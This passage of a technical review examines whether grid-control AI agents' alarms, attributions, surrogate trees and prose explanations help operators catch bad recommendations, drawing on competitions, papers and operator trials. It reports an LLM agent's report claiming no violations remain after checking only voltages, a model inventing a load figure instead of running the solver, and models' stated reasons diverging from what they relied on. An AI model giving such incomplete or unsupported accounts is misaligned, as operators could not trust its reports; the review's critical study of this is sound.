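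### An alarm when the agent may fail

The 2021 competition, described in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), tested one such prompt. Agents had to operate the grid and send an alarm when they had low confidence in their own actions. The alarm named one of three areas of the grid but gave no cause, degree of confidence or alternative action.

An agent that raised alarms constantly would be useless, so the organisers gave each agent an "attention budget" that represented an operator's limited attention. Each alarm used 1 point, and the budget grew by 1.5 points a day, up to a maximum of 3.

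An alarm was valid if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the grid failed, with 35 minutes as the ideal. Any later and an operator would have no time to study the problem. Any earlier and the warning would be too vague. The published formula for a valid alarm is

score = 100 × (1 − |35 − minutes of warning| / 25) × area factor

The area factor was 1 for the right area and 0.67 for a wrong one, so a warning 20 minutes ahead would score 40 or about 27, respectively. An agent that failed without a valid alarm scored −200, and one that avoided failure scored 100. This alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of operating the grid made up the rest.

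The two best agents each completed 16 of 24 week-long scenarios. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of its eight. Several of the failures without a valid alarm came soon after the opponent disconnected an important line, which left too little time for a useful warning.

The individual scores don't fit the printed formula. For example, an alarm 40 minutes ahead should score 80 or about 54, but its listed score is 64. Squaring the fraction before subtracting it reproduces every listed score. For this alarm, 1 − (5/25)² is 0.96, and two thirds of 96 is 64. If this was the formula used, eight of the nine valid alarms named the wrong area. Nine alarms are too few to show that the agents did worse than guessing, but Marot and colleagues also judged them poor at locating the failure. An operator who trusted the alarm would often have looked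 in the wrong place first.

The winner sent 0.63 alarms a day and the runner-up 0.78, or roughly 80 and 105 alarms over the simulated days that each agent survived. They correctly predicted five and four failures. Because most alarms were not followed by a failure, operators might reasonably start to ignore them. However, some of these alarms may have marked real danger that the agent then escaped, and one alarm every day or two is a light burden.

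An alarm helps only if the agent tends to be less confident when its recommendations are bad. Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are bad, and flags 20. If the flags are unrelated to the errors, about two of the bad recommendations will be among the 20. An operator who checks only flagged recommendations will miss the other eight, which they might have checked if there had been no alarm. If the flags cover eight of the ten bad ones, the operator can catch most of the errors by checking 20 recommendations instead of 100.

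An agent's confidence becomes harder to estimate correctly as the agent improves. Marot and colleagues wrote a simple rule that raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. The rule gave successful alarms in 14 of 24 scenarios when added to a program that took no remedial actions, but in only 10 when added to an expert program that did. Simulating the loss of further lines raised the totals to 21 and 13. The expert program solved the simple problems, so its remaining failures had more complicated causes that the rule couldn't detect.

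The competition also gave every agent complete and accurate data on the current state of the grid, so it didn't test whether an alarm would warn of a stale measurement or a wrong breaker status. The winning agent raised an alarm only when its simulations found no way to relieve an overload, so it would not have raised one if bad data hid the overload.

### What a Shapley value measures

Feature attribution answers a different question: how much did each input contribute to the agent's choice? The most common method uses Shapley values, which come from a way of dividing a payoff fairly among people who cooperate. For input *i* out of *n* inputs, the value is

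φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when only those inputs are known. The second bracket is the change in that average when input *i* is also known. The first bracket weights these changes so that every order of revealing the inputs counts equally.

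In the earlier five-substation grid, splitting substation A relieved the line between B and C. Suppose an agent gives that split a score between 0 and 1, based on two inputs:

| Known inputs | Average score for the split |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 |
| Loading of the line between B and C (109%) | 0.50 |
| Output of the smaller power station (100 MW) | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.90 |

Only two orders are possible. Learning the loading adds 0.30 to the score if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes second. Learning the output adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second.

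φ(loading) = ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.60 = 0.45

φ(output) = ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.40 = 0.25

The starting score of 0.20 and the two attributions add up to the final score of 0.90. A display might show the attributions as two bars, with the loading nearly twice as important as the output.

Those bars don't show whether the split is safe. As before, the split works if the line from A to E has a limit of 220 MW but overloads it if the limit is 190 MW. An agent that has learned to ignore this line will produce the same bars in both cases. One load-flow calculation would show whether the split overloads the line.

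An attribution can still point an operator to a doubtful input. If the meter on the line between B and C has been faulty since morning, the bar of 0.45 shows that the recommendation depends heavily on that meter's reading. A rule trace offers the same kind of check. A value close to zero for the line from A to E would reveal even more, but a display that lists only the most influential inputs would omit it.

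The bars also depend on a baseline that the operator doesn't see. *Using SHAP Values and Machine Learning to Understand Trends* (2023) uses the average of all predictions in the training database as its baseline. A different database changes the baseline and therefore the attributions, even though the agent and its recommendation stay the same.

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Power Systems* (2022) gives a good argument for trusting the method itself, because it used Shapley values to recover distribution factors. In the earlier two-line grid, the north line's factor is two thirds, so a transfer of 300 MW puts 200 MW on it. If the average transfer is 240 MW, the average flow is 160 MW, and the Shapley value of the transfer is the 40 MW difference in flow. Dividing this by the 60 MW difference in transfer gives two thirds, the correct factor. So attributions can reveal physics only if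 the model has learned it.

### Attributions for emergency and corrective control

*Explainable AI in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Emergency Control* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applied explanation methods to agents that act in grid emergencies. According to Marot and colleagues, work of this kind gives people a series of summary plots. A summary plot typically combines attributions from many states, so it describes the agent's general behaviour, but an operator in an emergency needs to know about one action in one state.

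*Data-driven active corrective control in power systems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar method in more detail. Its agent changes generator output to clear overloads on a 36-bus grid, including after N-1 faults. The agent's reward falls when lines are overloaded or generators change their output, and it receives a large penalty if the grid fails. Its inputs include the power at generators, loads, lines and buses, and the loading of each line.

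An exact Shapley calculation needs *v*(*S*) for every set of inputs. With 20 inputs there are 1,048,576 sets, and each additional input doubles that number. Li and colleagues instead use Deep-SHAP, which estimates the attributions by working backwards through the neural network. They also remove some of the normal states before calculating, because most records describe a grid in which nothing is wrong. This focuses the analysis on the states that matter, but changes the average against which the method measures each input.

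They conclude that the method improves the agent's transparency and reliability. The claim about transparency is plausible. But calculating attributions for a trained agent doesn't change its actions, so reliability improves only if somebody uses the attributions to find and correct a fault or to reject a bad recommendation.

### Surrogate trees and how well they match

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the agent. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) popularised decision trees as surrogates. The agent's trained network labels many states with the action it would take, and a standard algorithm fits a tree to those examples. Anyone can then follow the tree from the top, answering one question at each branch until they reach an action.

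An ordinary decision tree tests one input at a time, such as whether a line's loading is above 95%. In *Enhanced Oblique Decision Tree Enabled Policy Extraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dai, Chen and colleagues used an oblique tree to imitate an emergency-control agent. Each branch of an oblique tree tests a weighted combination of inputs, such as whether 0.6 times one loading plus 0.4 times another is above 0.9. An oblique tree can need fewer branches than an ordinary tree to imitate a neural network, but an operator would find each branch harder to judge.

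The usual measure of a surrogate's accuracy is agreement:

agreement = states in which both choose the same action / all states tested

Other measures of how well a tree copies an agent can give different results. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained decision trees of various depths to copy an agent that balances a pole on a cart. As ordinary trees became deeper, their numerical error generally fell, but the share of actions that matched the agent's stayed about the same.

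A tree can also have high overall agreement with the agent but differ from it in the states that matter most. Suppose a test set has 10,000 states, of which 50 follow a serious fault. A tree that matches the agent in every ordinary state and in none of the 50 has an agreement of 99.5%. An operator who read the tree after a serious fault would get a clear but wrong explanation of the agent's action. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that explanations from extracted policies are often inconsistent with the agent's behaviour.

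*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* reports a recent test on a 14-substation grid. The researchers trained a neural agent with 219 possible actions and recorded its choices only when at least one line was loaded above 85%. They then used these choices to build a decision tree with 100 leaves. The tree chose the same action as the agent in 78.3% of test states. Agreement rose to 99.9% when a match among the top three actions was enough.

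The first figure means that the tree disagreed with the agent in more than one state in five. If the network made the recommendation and the tree supplied the explanation, the operator would regularly read a justification for a different action. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the agent relied heavily on two actions, which reconfigured substations 8 and 3.

Even when the tree and the agent agreed, they relied on different inputs. The agent's choice depended most on the loading of line 11, while the tree's prediction depended mainly on which busbar a particular piece of equipment was connected to. The tree might correctly predict that the agent will reconfigure substation 8, but an operator who read the tree's branches would misunderstand why.

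Replacing the agent with the tree solves this problem, because the branches then record exactly how the recommender reached its answer, like the rule trace in an expert system. The tree also kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test runs, compared with 37 for the neural agent. One likely reason is that the agent was not fully trained, so a better-trained network might reverse the result.

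An action can still be unsafe even if its trace is faithful. In one successful run, the tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. The tree's main branches test how the busbars are connected rather than how heavily the lines are loaded, so an operator could confirm every condition on the path without learning about the overload. The researchers recommend separate safeguards, including checks for possible faults and a fallback for unfamiliar states.

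### What developers can do with these explanations

Attributions and trees can still be useful to developers long before an operator sees them. Developers can study thousands of simulated states with known outcomes, without the time pressure of a live decision. Gilbert's review similarly concluded that rule traces helped developers more than they helped users.

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) plots each input's attribution against its value to see whether an agent controlling industrial compressed air has learned a physically plausible relationship. It also examines single decisions to debug unusual cases. On a power grid, the same plots might show that an agent splits a substation because of the output of a distant power station that barely affects the overloaded line. Developers could then correct the agent before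 anyone relied on it.

A tree is also much easier to verify automatically than a neural network, and the 2018 method was originally developed for that reason. But a proof about the tree does not cover the network, so if the network still makes the recommendations, they can be unsafe in states where the two disagree.

Developers can also look for failures directly. Marzari and colleagues collect the states in which an agent acts unsafely during training, then restart part of the training from those states. On a small grid with six substations, this gave higher rewards and fewer breaches of a 95% loading limit over 50 training runs for each method. The method doesn't require an explanation of why the agent failed. Developers would have to compare it with feature attributions to know whether attributions find faults that it misses.

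### Explainable agents in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Marzari and colleagues still called explainability an open challenge for these agents. They plan to develop counterfactual explanations, which show how a recommendation would change if the inputs were different. For example, the display could show that the agent would not have split the substation if the line's loading had been below 104%. This would help an operator who suspects the reading is a few points too high.

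AINETUS, which grew out of the European research project AI4REALNET, is the largest attempt to combine such tools in a single package. LF Energy's *AINETUS* lists the platform as an open-source project at the "sandbox" stage. Its agents recommend topological actions and redispatch. Voltage control is still only planned, so operators would need another tool to check voltages.

Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, describes an interface called InteractiveAI that shows the grid, risk notifications and suggested actions. It is backed by several reinforcement-learning agents, a fast neural approximation of the load flow, an explainability dashboard and a module that predicts when an agent will fail. That module follows a suggestion from the 2021 competition that a learned alarm might outperform a hand-written rule.

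Other parts of the project address problems that the competition left out. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* describes a use case in which the assistant alerts the operator when limitations in the data prevent full autonomy. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, mentions "what-if" visual tools for operators. If these tools let operators change a doubtful input and see how the recommendation changes, they will provide a better check than a static list of attributions.

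LF Energy says that operators will be able to evaluate the recommendations "with confidence", but gives no measurements of how well they do so. In February 2026, Bessa reported that the project had developed and tested the components and planned to integrate them on a virtual machine at RTE in April. The release schedule runs to March 2027, when the project ends.

RTE and TenneT contribute to AINETUS, and TSOs also helped design the benchmark that Marzari and colleagues use. This gives the developers realistic problems to work on, but no operators took part in the tests of the enliteAI assistant or the surrogate tree. The alarm competition represented the operator as a budget that fell by 1 with every alarm. AI4REALNET has an evaluation protocol that, according to CORDIS, covers technical performance and the balance between AI and human.

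## Language-model agents that explain their recommendations in prose

A large language model can propose an action and write a paragraph to justify it, whereas the developers of a reinforcement-learning agent have to add any explanation separately. Operators can read the paragraph without training, and one sentence can connect a power line, a limit and a reason, which a bar chart of Shapley values can't do. But a language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, and nothing in that process makes the text agree with the physics of the grid.

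### Why the model needs a load-flow program

In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) gave three recent models the data for standard test grids and asked them for the voltages and flows. GPT-5.5's line flows were wrong by an average of 3.1 MW on a 14-bus grid and 98.8 MW on a 118-bus grid. When the model could call PandaPower, an open-source load-flow program, its average error was about 0.0025 MW on both grids.

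The model's mistakes are hard to spot by reading. In another example, an older model added up three loads and reported 900 W of active power, 913.2 VA of apparent power and 100 var of reactive power. The first two figures are right, but a reader would have to calculate √(913.2² − 900²) to notice that the third should be 154.7 var.

Most designs therefore leave the arithmetic to a solver:

1. The language model reads the request and calls a load-flow program to calculate the state of the grid.
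2. It proposes a remedial action.
3. The load-flow program recalculates the grid with the action applied.
4. If a limit is still violated, the model tries something else. Otherwise it writes a report.

Rojas and colleagues add a rule that a number may reach the operator only if a trusted program calculated it and it passed a check. If the check fails, the system should report the failure. In *Grid-Agent* (2025), one agent plans the actions and another tests them on a copy of the grid. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) trains a model to propose switching plans for use after a utility has shut off lines for public safety. The model outputs a structured list of actions, which existing grid software can verify more easily than a paragraph.

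### GridDebugAgent and a line outage

GridDebugAgent, one of the systems that Rojas and colleagues built, diagnoses and repairs violations on a simulated grid. Ordinary code first collects data and classifies the problem using fixed rules. GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, then works on the problem with tools that query the grid, simulate it, diagnose violations, change the grid, and save snapshots and notes. The permitted changes include switching lines, adjusting generators and cutting off load. After making changes, the agent reruns the load flow and checks the limits. It stops when it finds no violations or after 50 iterations.

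In the run that the paper prints, the user asks the agent to disconnect line 2–3 and report any voltage violations or overloads. The agent saves a snapshot, opens the line, runs an AC load flow and checks the voltages. Bus 5 is at 1.07 times its nominal voltage and bus 7 is at 1.09, above the limit of 1.05. The agent lowers the voltage setpoints of two generators to 1.05 and runs the load flow again, and the voltage check finds no violations. It then writes a short report, which mixes statements that the solver supports with others that it doesn't:

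| Statement in the report | Support in the printed run |
|---|---|
| Buses 5 and 7 were at 1.07 and 1.09 | Load flow after the outage |
| Lowering the setpoints removed the high voltages | Load flows before and after the change |
| The outage caused the high voltages | None, because the agent ran no load flow before opening the line |
| All violations are gone and the grid is within limits | A voltage check, but no check of line loading |

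The stated cause is probably wrong. Elsewhere in the paper, a load flow on the intact 14-bus grid gives 1.070 at bus 5, 1.062 at bus 6 and 1.090 at bus 7. The outage example may use a different grid, since its grid isn't named, but the matching values suggest that the voltages were already too high before the line opened. If it is the same grid, opening the line reduced the number of violations from three to two.

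The remedial action works even if the explanation is wrong. But an operator who believed the explanation might restore the old setpoints once the line was back in service, and the high voltages would return. Running a load flow on the saved snapshot would have quickly shown whether the explanation was right.

The missing overload check is more dangerous, because the user had asked about overloads and the report implies there are none. An operator who read only the report would have no reason to check for them. The list of tool calls shows that the check is missing, so a display should include that list.

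Rojas and colleagues tested the agent on 39 scenarios, 13 on each of three grids. They compared it with a language model that had to propose one action without running a simulation.

| Test grid | Repaired by GridDebugAgent | Repaired by the model alone | Violations at the start | After GridDebugAgent | After the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | 8 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 48 | 8 | 36 |
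| 30-bus | 6 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 128 | 67 | 122 |
| 57-bus | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 321 | 162 | 317 |

The agent repaired 17 scenarios and the model alone repaired three. Access to a simulator clearly helps, but the agent could also make dozens of attempts while the model alone had one. The paper doesn't compare either with a conventional optimiser, so it's unclear how many of the other 22 scenarios had a solution. The table of results also leaves out how much load the agent cut off, and a repair that disconnected customers unnecessarily would still count as a success.

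The researchers scored each repair by rerunning PandaPower on the final grid, so the agent gained nothing by falsely reporting success. Neither operators nor another model judged the written reports. The paper does propose a measure of whether a report is faithful to the solver:

faithfulness = numbers in the report that match the solver's values / all numbers in the report

A voltage matches if it is within 0.001 of the solver's value, and a line flow matches if it is within 1%. The measure covers only numbers, so the outage report, whose voltages all match, would score 100% despite its unsupported statement about the cause.

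### A plan to restore loads 5, 6 and 8

*An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (Chowdhury and Li, 2026) separates calculation from language more strictly. Its system restores supply on a local distribution grid after an outage. At each step it can reconnect a load, repair a line, close a normally open tie line or start a local generator.

Ordinary code lists the possible actions and ranks them to produce a shortlist. The system's agents all run on GPT-5.4. One advises on which types of action to prefer, and another writes four to six plans of three to six actions each. Code then simulates every plan on a copy of the grid, with an AC load flow after each action. A third agent chooses a plan, the system carries out only the first action of that plan, and the process starts again. A separate agent writes the explanation.

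In the example from the 33-bus test grid, the chosen plan reconnects loads 5, 6 and 8, in that order. The deterministic evaluation shows that the plan keeps voltages between 0.95 and 1.05, overloads no line and restores one critical load. It also calculates how much load each plan restores, weighted by priority. Anyone with the same grid model can repeat these calculations.

The written explanation adds the reasons for the choice. It describes the plan as restoring a critical load, achieving "strong" weighted load and needing no additional setup, and the alternatives as restoring less weighted load *or* no critical load. It gives no figures, so an operator can't tell whether the best alternative was 1% or 30% behind. The program had already calculated the figures and could have printed them. Chowdhury and Li say the plan had the highest weighted load of all the candidates, but the explanation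 would also fit a plan that came second.

The explanation also leaves out which of the three loads is critical. The system carries out only the first action before planning again, so if load 8 is the critical one, reconnecting load 5 doesn't restore it, and the next plan may not include load 8.

A more basic problem is that the explaining agent has no record of why the first agent chose the plan. It receives the same evaluations as the first agent, which returns only the plan's number and a confidence value. Chowdhury and Li argue that because both agents use the same evidence, the explanation is not "a detached post-hoc narrative". The shared evidence does make factual errors less likely, but the text would be the same whether the lack of additional setup decided the choice or the explaining agent noticed it afterwards.

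The explanation doesn't cover the shortlist at all, so, as with the filters in RTE's newer package, an operator can't tell what it left out. The score for each action is

score = 0.40 × weighted load restored + 0.25 × extra load brought within reach + 0.35 × (1 if the load is critical, 0 if not)

This formula adds amounts of load to a yes-or-no value, so the ranking depends on the unit used for load. Suppose a critical load of 0.05 MW has a priority weight of 3, an ordinary load of 0.4 MW has a weight of 1, and neither brings more load within reach. In megawatts, the critical load scores 0.41 and the ordinary load scores 0.16. In kilowatts, they score 60.35 and 160, so the order reverses.

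Chowdhury and Li compared the framework with four alternatives on the same 25 simulated outages for each grid. The table gives the weighted load restored with a limit of ten actions:

| Method | 33-bus | 69-bus | 118-bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | 2.82 | 3.20 | 3.23 |
| Tree search with simulation | 2.73 | 3.01 | 2.47 |
| One language-model agent in all roles | 2.55 | 2.38 | 2.26 |
| Actor-critic reinforcement learning | 2.02 | 2.39 | 2.18 |
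| Deep Q-network reinforcement learning | 1.94 | 2.24 | 1.98 |

The framework came first in all these tests and in three more with a limit of fifteen actions. Its lead over tree search was 31% on the 118-bus grid with ten actions, but only 3–7% in the other five settings. The paper does not report how much the results vary between outages. On the 33-bus grid, the framework restored slightly less critical load with fifteen actions than with ten (0.51 against 0.53), so differences of a few hundredths may be noise. A language model with a simulator is not automatically better than an ordinary search, since tree search beat the single language-model agent, whose plans went through the same simulation, in all six settings.

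None of these figures measures the explanations. On the 118-bus grid, Chowdhury and Li found that every explanation was valid JSON, a standard data format, which shows only that other software could read it. They examined the content of one explanation themselves and didn't ask operators or another model to judge any. They also didn't test whether written reasons lead people to accept wrong advice, as experiments in other fields have.

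### Language models in RTE's competition environment

In the MIT master's thesis *Toward An Explainable Electric Power Grid Operation Assistant Using Large Language Models*, Ravichandran (2025) tested agents with a naive design and agents that could call tools. The tests used the L2RPN environment, which RTE created for its competitions. The agents did better in scenarios that required them to explore different actions, but struggled to run the grid in a steady state. This weakness matters for a control-room assistant because a real grid is in a steady state most of the time.

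Tools did not solve this, and Ravichandran found that the way the agents connected to their tools and to the test environment limited their performance. A shortage of computing power also restricted the choice of model and the length of the scenarios, so the results are weak evidence about what newer models could do. The thesis's abstract describes an evaluation on the benchmark but does not mention operators judging the explanations.

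### Keeping invented numbers out of the text

A language model with access to a solver may not use it. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an agent for studying new grid connections. When a user asked for the maximum load at one bus, the model answered about 127 MW without running the calculation. The verified limit was 3.9 MW. The developers then instructed the model not to invent figures, sent such questions directly to the solver, and added a scanner that checks answers for unsupported numbers. The scanner checks each conversation turn as a whole and doesn't trace individual numbers, so it could presumably miss an invented figure in an answer that also contains real ones.

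Control-room assistants need a stricter safeguard. *eGridGPT*, a report from the US national laboratory NLR, proposes an assistant that suggests actions and simulates them on a digital twin, a computer model of the actual grid. The report presents its work as the first research effort to apply language models in the grid control room. NLR's *Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Power Grid* describes newer agents that run studies, check results and summarise them, with human review still part of validation.

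Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, note that eGridGPT includes human validation but no mechanism that blocks an action until a person approves it. Their own assistant, built on a model of the Greek transmission grid, has such a mechanism. The assistant answers questions about measurements, forecasts and simulated outages and doesn't recommend remedial actions, but a recommender could handle numbers the same way.

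Each solver result has a label, such as F1, linked to its value, unit, time and source. The language model must write the label instead of the number, and a separate program inserts the value. If the model writes a number itself, the program withholds the answer and shows a plain summary of the results. Every answer ends with a list of the cited values and the calculation that produced them. If the model cites the wrong line's loading, for example, an operator can find the mistake in that list.

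The safeguard held in all 590 runs of the main test, in which the assistant succeeded at 93.7% of its tasks. Without it, the solver's results supported the numbers in only 39.2% of the same model's answers. That model was fairly small, and a stronger one might do better without the safeguard. Scripts scored most of the answers, and two authors judged the ambiguous ones without knowing which version had produced them. No operators took part in the scoring.

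### Assumptions behind a correct number

A link to the solver shows where a number came from, but the solver may have had poor inputs. To simulate a given hour, the Greek assistant takes the measured total demand and divides it equally among the loads in its model. Suppose a city uses 150 MW, a town uses 50 MW, and a single line with a limit of 140 MW supplies the city. An equal split gives each 100 MW, so the solver calculates that the line is at 71% of its limit when the true figure is 107%. The answer would show 71% with the correct label, unit and time. Mylonas and colleagues include the name of the calculation and its settings in each answer, but an operator would also need to see the assumption that demand is split equally.

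An operator's request can contain a false assumption. For example, an operator who confuses two lines might ask how to relieve an overload on one that is at 80% of its limit. An assistant could recommend redispatch without correcting the mistake, and every number in its answer could still be accurate. *PS-HalluBench* (2026), a set of power-system test questions, classifies accepting a false premise as a separate type of error, and also tests whether models decline to answer when they should. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests the steps behind an answer, including whether an agent validates its proposed action and leaves an auditable record. Such a record would expose a missing overload check like the one in the GridDebugAgent run.

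### Testing whether a stated reason mattered

In *Task-Conditional Faithfulness Auditing of Multimodal LLMs for Grid Diagnosis*, Zhao, Yue and Wang (2026) test whether a model's stated reasons influenced its choice, which linking numbers to a solver can't show. They give the model the grid's topology, its measurements and a written incident report, and ask it how much it relied on each. They then remove each input in turn and measure how much the answer changes.

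Suppose the model attributes half its answer to the topology, half to the measurements and none to the incident report, but the removals show actual shares of 10%, 10% and 80%. In that case, the model mostly copied the incident report. The method compares the two sets of shares using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical proportions and about 0.17 here.

The researchers tested three small models on 39-bus and 118-bus grids, including cases where the incident report gave away the answer or contradicted the other data. In these cases, the evidence the models said they relied on was slightly closer to what an engineer would use than the evidence their behaviour showed they relied on, by 0.024 on the similarity scale. A report that gave away the answer raised the models' scores by 0.062, although they were supposed to work from the grid data. The audit was automatic and involved no operators.

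The method tests broad categories of input, but an operator usually wants to know about one particular reason. Developers could adapt the method to test a single reason. In the restoration example, they could change the chosen plan so that it needed additional setup, keep its other results the same, and run the choosing agent again. If the agent still chose that plan, the lack of setup probably wasn't decisive. With fifteen actions on the 118-bus grid, the framework already takes about three minutes per action, so developers would need to run these tests before deployment.

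## Trials with grid operators, planned tests and legal requirements

An automated audit of a model's reasons can't show whether a person would notice a bad recommendation. In two published trials, one in the United States and one in the Netherlands, researchers gave a grid recommender to users qualified to judge it. They didn't set out to count the errors those users caught, but in the American trial the recommender made some bad recommendations that the researchers hadn't planted.

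### ACAT in a simulated control room

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested a recommender called ACAT (AI-Based Contingency Action Tool) in a replica of a utility's control room. ACAT proposes actions for violations that would follow the loss of a line or transformer. Its developers simulated many states of one grid and trained a neural network on the resulting violations. For a new violation, an algorithm compares the current state with known stable ones and works out a series of steps towards stability. The network then checks whether those steps would cause further violations.

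According to *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, the longer of two papers on the trial, the recommendations appeared on a large monitor as text listing locations and actions, such as shifting generation or shedding load (cutting off customers to protect the rest of the grid). Neither paper describes a display of reasons, predicted flows, alternatives or confidence. The trial is therefore evidence about how a person treats bare recommendations, and it can't show whether an explanation would have helped.

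The participant had good ways to check the advice. One console simulated the live grid, and another ran the same grid in PowerWorld, a commercial load-flow program, where he could try an action before taking it. He also had a paper operations manual. ACAT validated its steps with a neural network, so load flow was a more independent check on its advice than on that of the enliteAI assistant, which had already simulated its own suggestions.

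The only participant was a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems and experience at several utilities. Over parts of three days, he trained on a 118-bus test grid and then solved each scenario with and without ACAT, never repeating a scenario on the same day. Wenskovitch and colleagues count six scenarios in the shorter paper, but the longer paper lists seven and gives results for all of them. The table shows his first attempt without ACAT and his attempt with it. The times are apparently in seconds, since a trial lasted about ten minutes. The action penalty measures how much he changed on the simulated live grid.

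| Scenario | Time without ACAT | Time with ACAT | Action penalty without | Action penalty with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High voltages in the north (easy) | 591 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| High voltages in the west (easy) | 462 | 103 | 77 | 296 |
| Line loss, overloads in the west (easy) | 417 | 630 | 568 | 491 |
| Transformer loss in the south (medium) | 468 | 918 | 369 | 182 |
| Line loss, risk of voltage collapse (medium) | 605 | 721 | 448 | 592 |
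| Transformer loss in the west (medium) | 289 | 148 | 203 | 370 |
| Failure of the contingency solver (hard) | 560 | 746 | 565 | 876 |

The participant was slower with ACAT in four scenarios and faster in three. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in speed or number of actions, but with a single participant they could have detected only a very large one. Familiarity also strongly affected his times. When he repeated three of the scenarios without ACAT, his times fell to between 150 and 194, less than half his first times. The time of 0 is also unrelated to ACAT, because he remembered his earlier solution and entered it immediately.

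The researchers estimated his mental workload from his heartbeat, which becomes more regular as people concentrate harder. The estimate rose slightly earlier with ACAT, but his own workload ratings hardly differed, and he gave his performance the highest possible mark in every scenario.

That mark was too high at least once. In the western transformer scenario, with ACAT available, he found a solution in the study program that removed every violation. On the simulated live grid he left out one step, the switching of a reactor, because he was confident that the rest would be enough. It wasn't, and the total by which equipment was outside its limits came to 79, compared with 46 in his attempt without ACAT. He had checked the full plan properly, so no explanation of the original recommendation could have caught the mistake, but a prompt to rerun the load flow when the executed actions differ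 from the tested ones would have.

### Bad recommendations that the participant rejected

ACAT recommended shedding load too often. The participant handled every scenario without shedding any, which suggests that much of this advice was clearly worse than the available alternatives. ACAT also did not suggest switching lines or starting idle power stations, which operators commonly do. Its search was incomplete, and it did not follow the rule that operators cut off customers only as a last resort.

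The participant could recognise the load shedding as bad without any explanation, because the manual covered it. For low voltages, the manual allowed load shedding only if the predicted voltage after a fault fell below 0.90 of its nominal value and the voltage might collapse. A recommendation to shed load at 0.93 clearly breaks this rule. The researchers did not plant any action that looked ordinary but rested on a wrong forecast, which would have been a much harder test.

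His rejections also don't show that he could tell good advice from bad, because someone who ignored every recommendation would have rejected all the load shedding too. He often disregarded ACAT's output and said that interpreting it took longer than solving the problem himself, partly because it used bus numbers where operators use substation names. In the southern transformer scenario, his action penalty was half as large with ACAT and no violations remained, yet his trust in it stayed low. That could be under-reliance, but he had already solved the same scenario without ACAT and may simply have improved.

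In five scenarios, his average trust in ACAT was between 1.7 and 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the operating procedures. Low trust in a tool that sheds load unnecessarily is reasonable. The researchers concluded that greater transparency might not be enough to build trust and that the recommendations had to improve. They were right, because a better explanation of why ACAT recommended cutting off customers could have made the advice more persuasive without improving it.

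There is some evidence that he checked ACAT's recommendations. In the southern transformer scenario and the western overload scenario, he ran more system checks with ACAT than without it. The paper doesn't report what those checks showed or which recommendations he then accepted.

In the hardest scenario, he lost his main means of checking because PowerWorld's contingency analysis failed to find a solution. He had to rely on the manual and, when it was available, ACAT. With ACAT he left no violations. The paper describes his action penalty in that run as only slightly higher, but it was 55% higher on the simulated live grid. A control room is most likely to need a recommender in this kind of emergency, and a wrong recommendation would be hardest to catch there. It would therefore be a good scenario in which to plant a wrong recommendation deliberately.

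### Eight operators and the GridOptions screens

TenneT tested GridOptions in the control room with all eight senior operators in the user group, one at a time. Viebahn and colleagues gave each operator a questionnaire about AI tools and then 11 small tasks in the software. They recorded whether the operator completed each task alone, completed it with help or failed. Three operators returned for a second session, in which they worked freely on a few larger tasks and then rated the tool's usability and their own workload. The researchers picked two of them for their excellent results in the first session and the third for weaker results.

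| Measure, from 0 to 100 | Score | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload | 0 | 3 |
| Match with the behaviour the designers expected | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency between operators | 99.3 | 3 |

These are good results for the interface. No operator failed a task, and four needed no help. Two others asked only about the substation drawings.

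The high task success shows that operators can navigate the tool. Each of the 11 small tasks had a known correct action, such as opening the right table. An operator could complete them all and score 100 while examining a strategy based on the wrong forecast.

The perfect match with expected behaviour is even less informative about checking. The researchers recorded a sequence of 20 steps, from opening the tool to viewing the switching actions, and none of them involves comparing the tool's data with an outside source. An operator who phoned a solar park to check its expected output would presumably have deviated from the sequence and lowered the score.

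The trust score comes from questions about general confidence in AI tools, familiarity with them and willingness to use them every day. The operators had little familiarity with such tools, were neutral about relying on them and differed over how much transparency they needed. The workload of zero comes from three people doing a few tasks without an emergency. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that a more stressful situation might give different results.

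They also acknowledge the most important gap, which is that the AI never gave a less than ideal solution during the test. They suggest that later tests could examine whether the tool helps operators detect and deal with one. They expect that people with less trust might check the AI more, especially when their workload is low. That is plausible, but this trial can't confirm it because the operators had no such solutions to detect.

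Koster later collected expert feedback on a redesigned interface for this kind of tool. Such feedback can reveal a confusing layout, but it doesn't measure how many errors the experts would miss while using the interface.

### What eight operators could show

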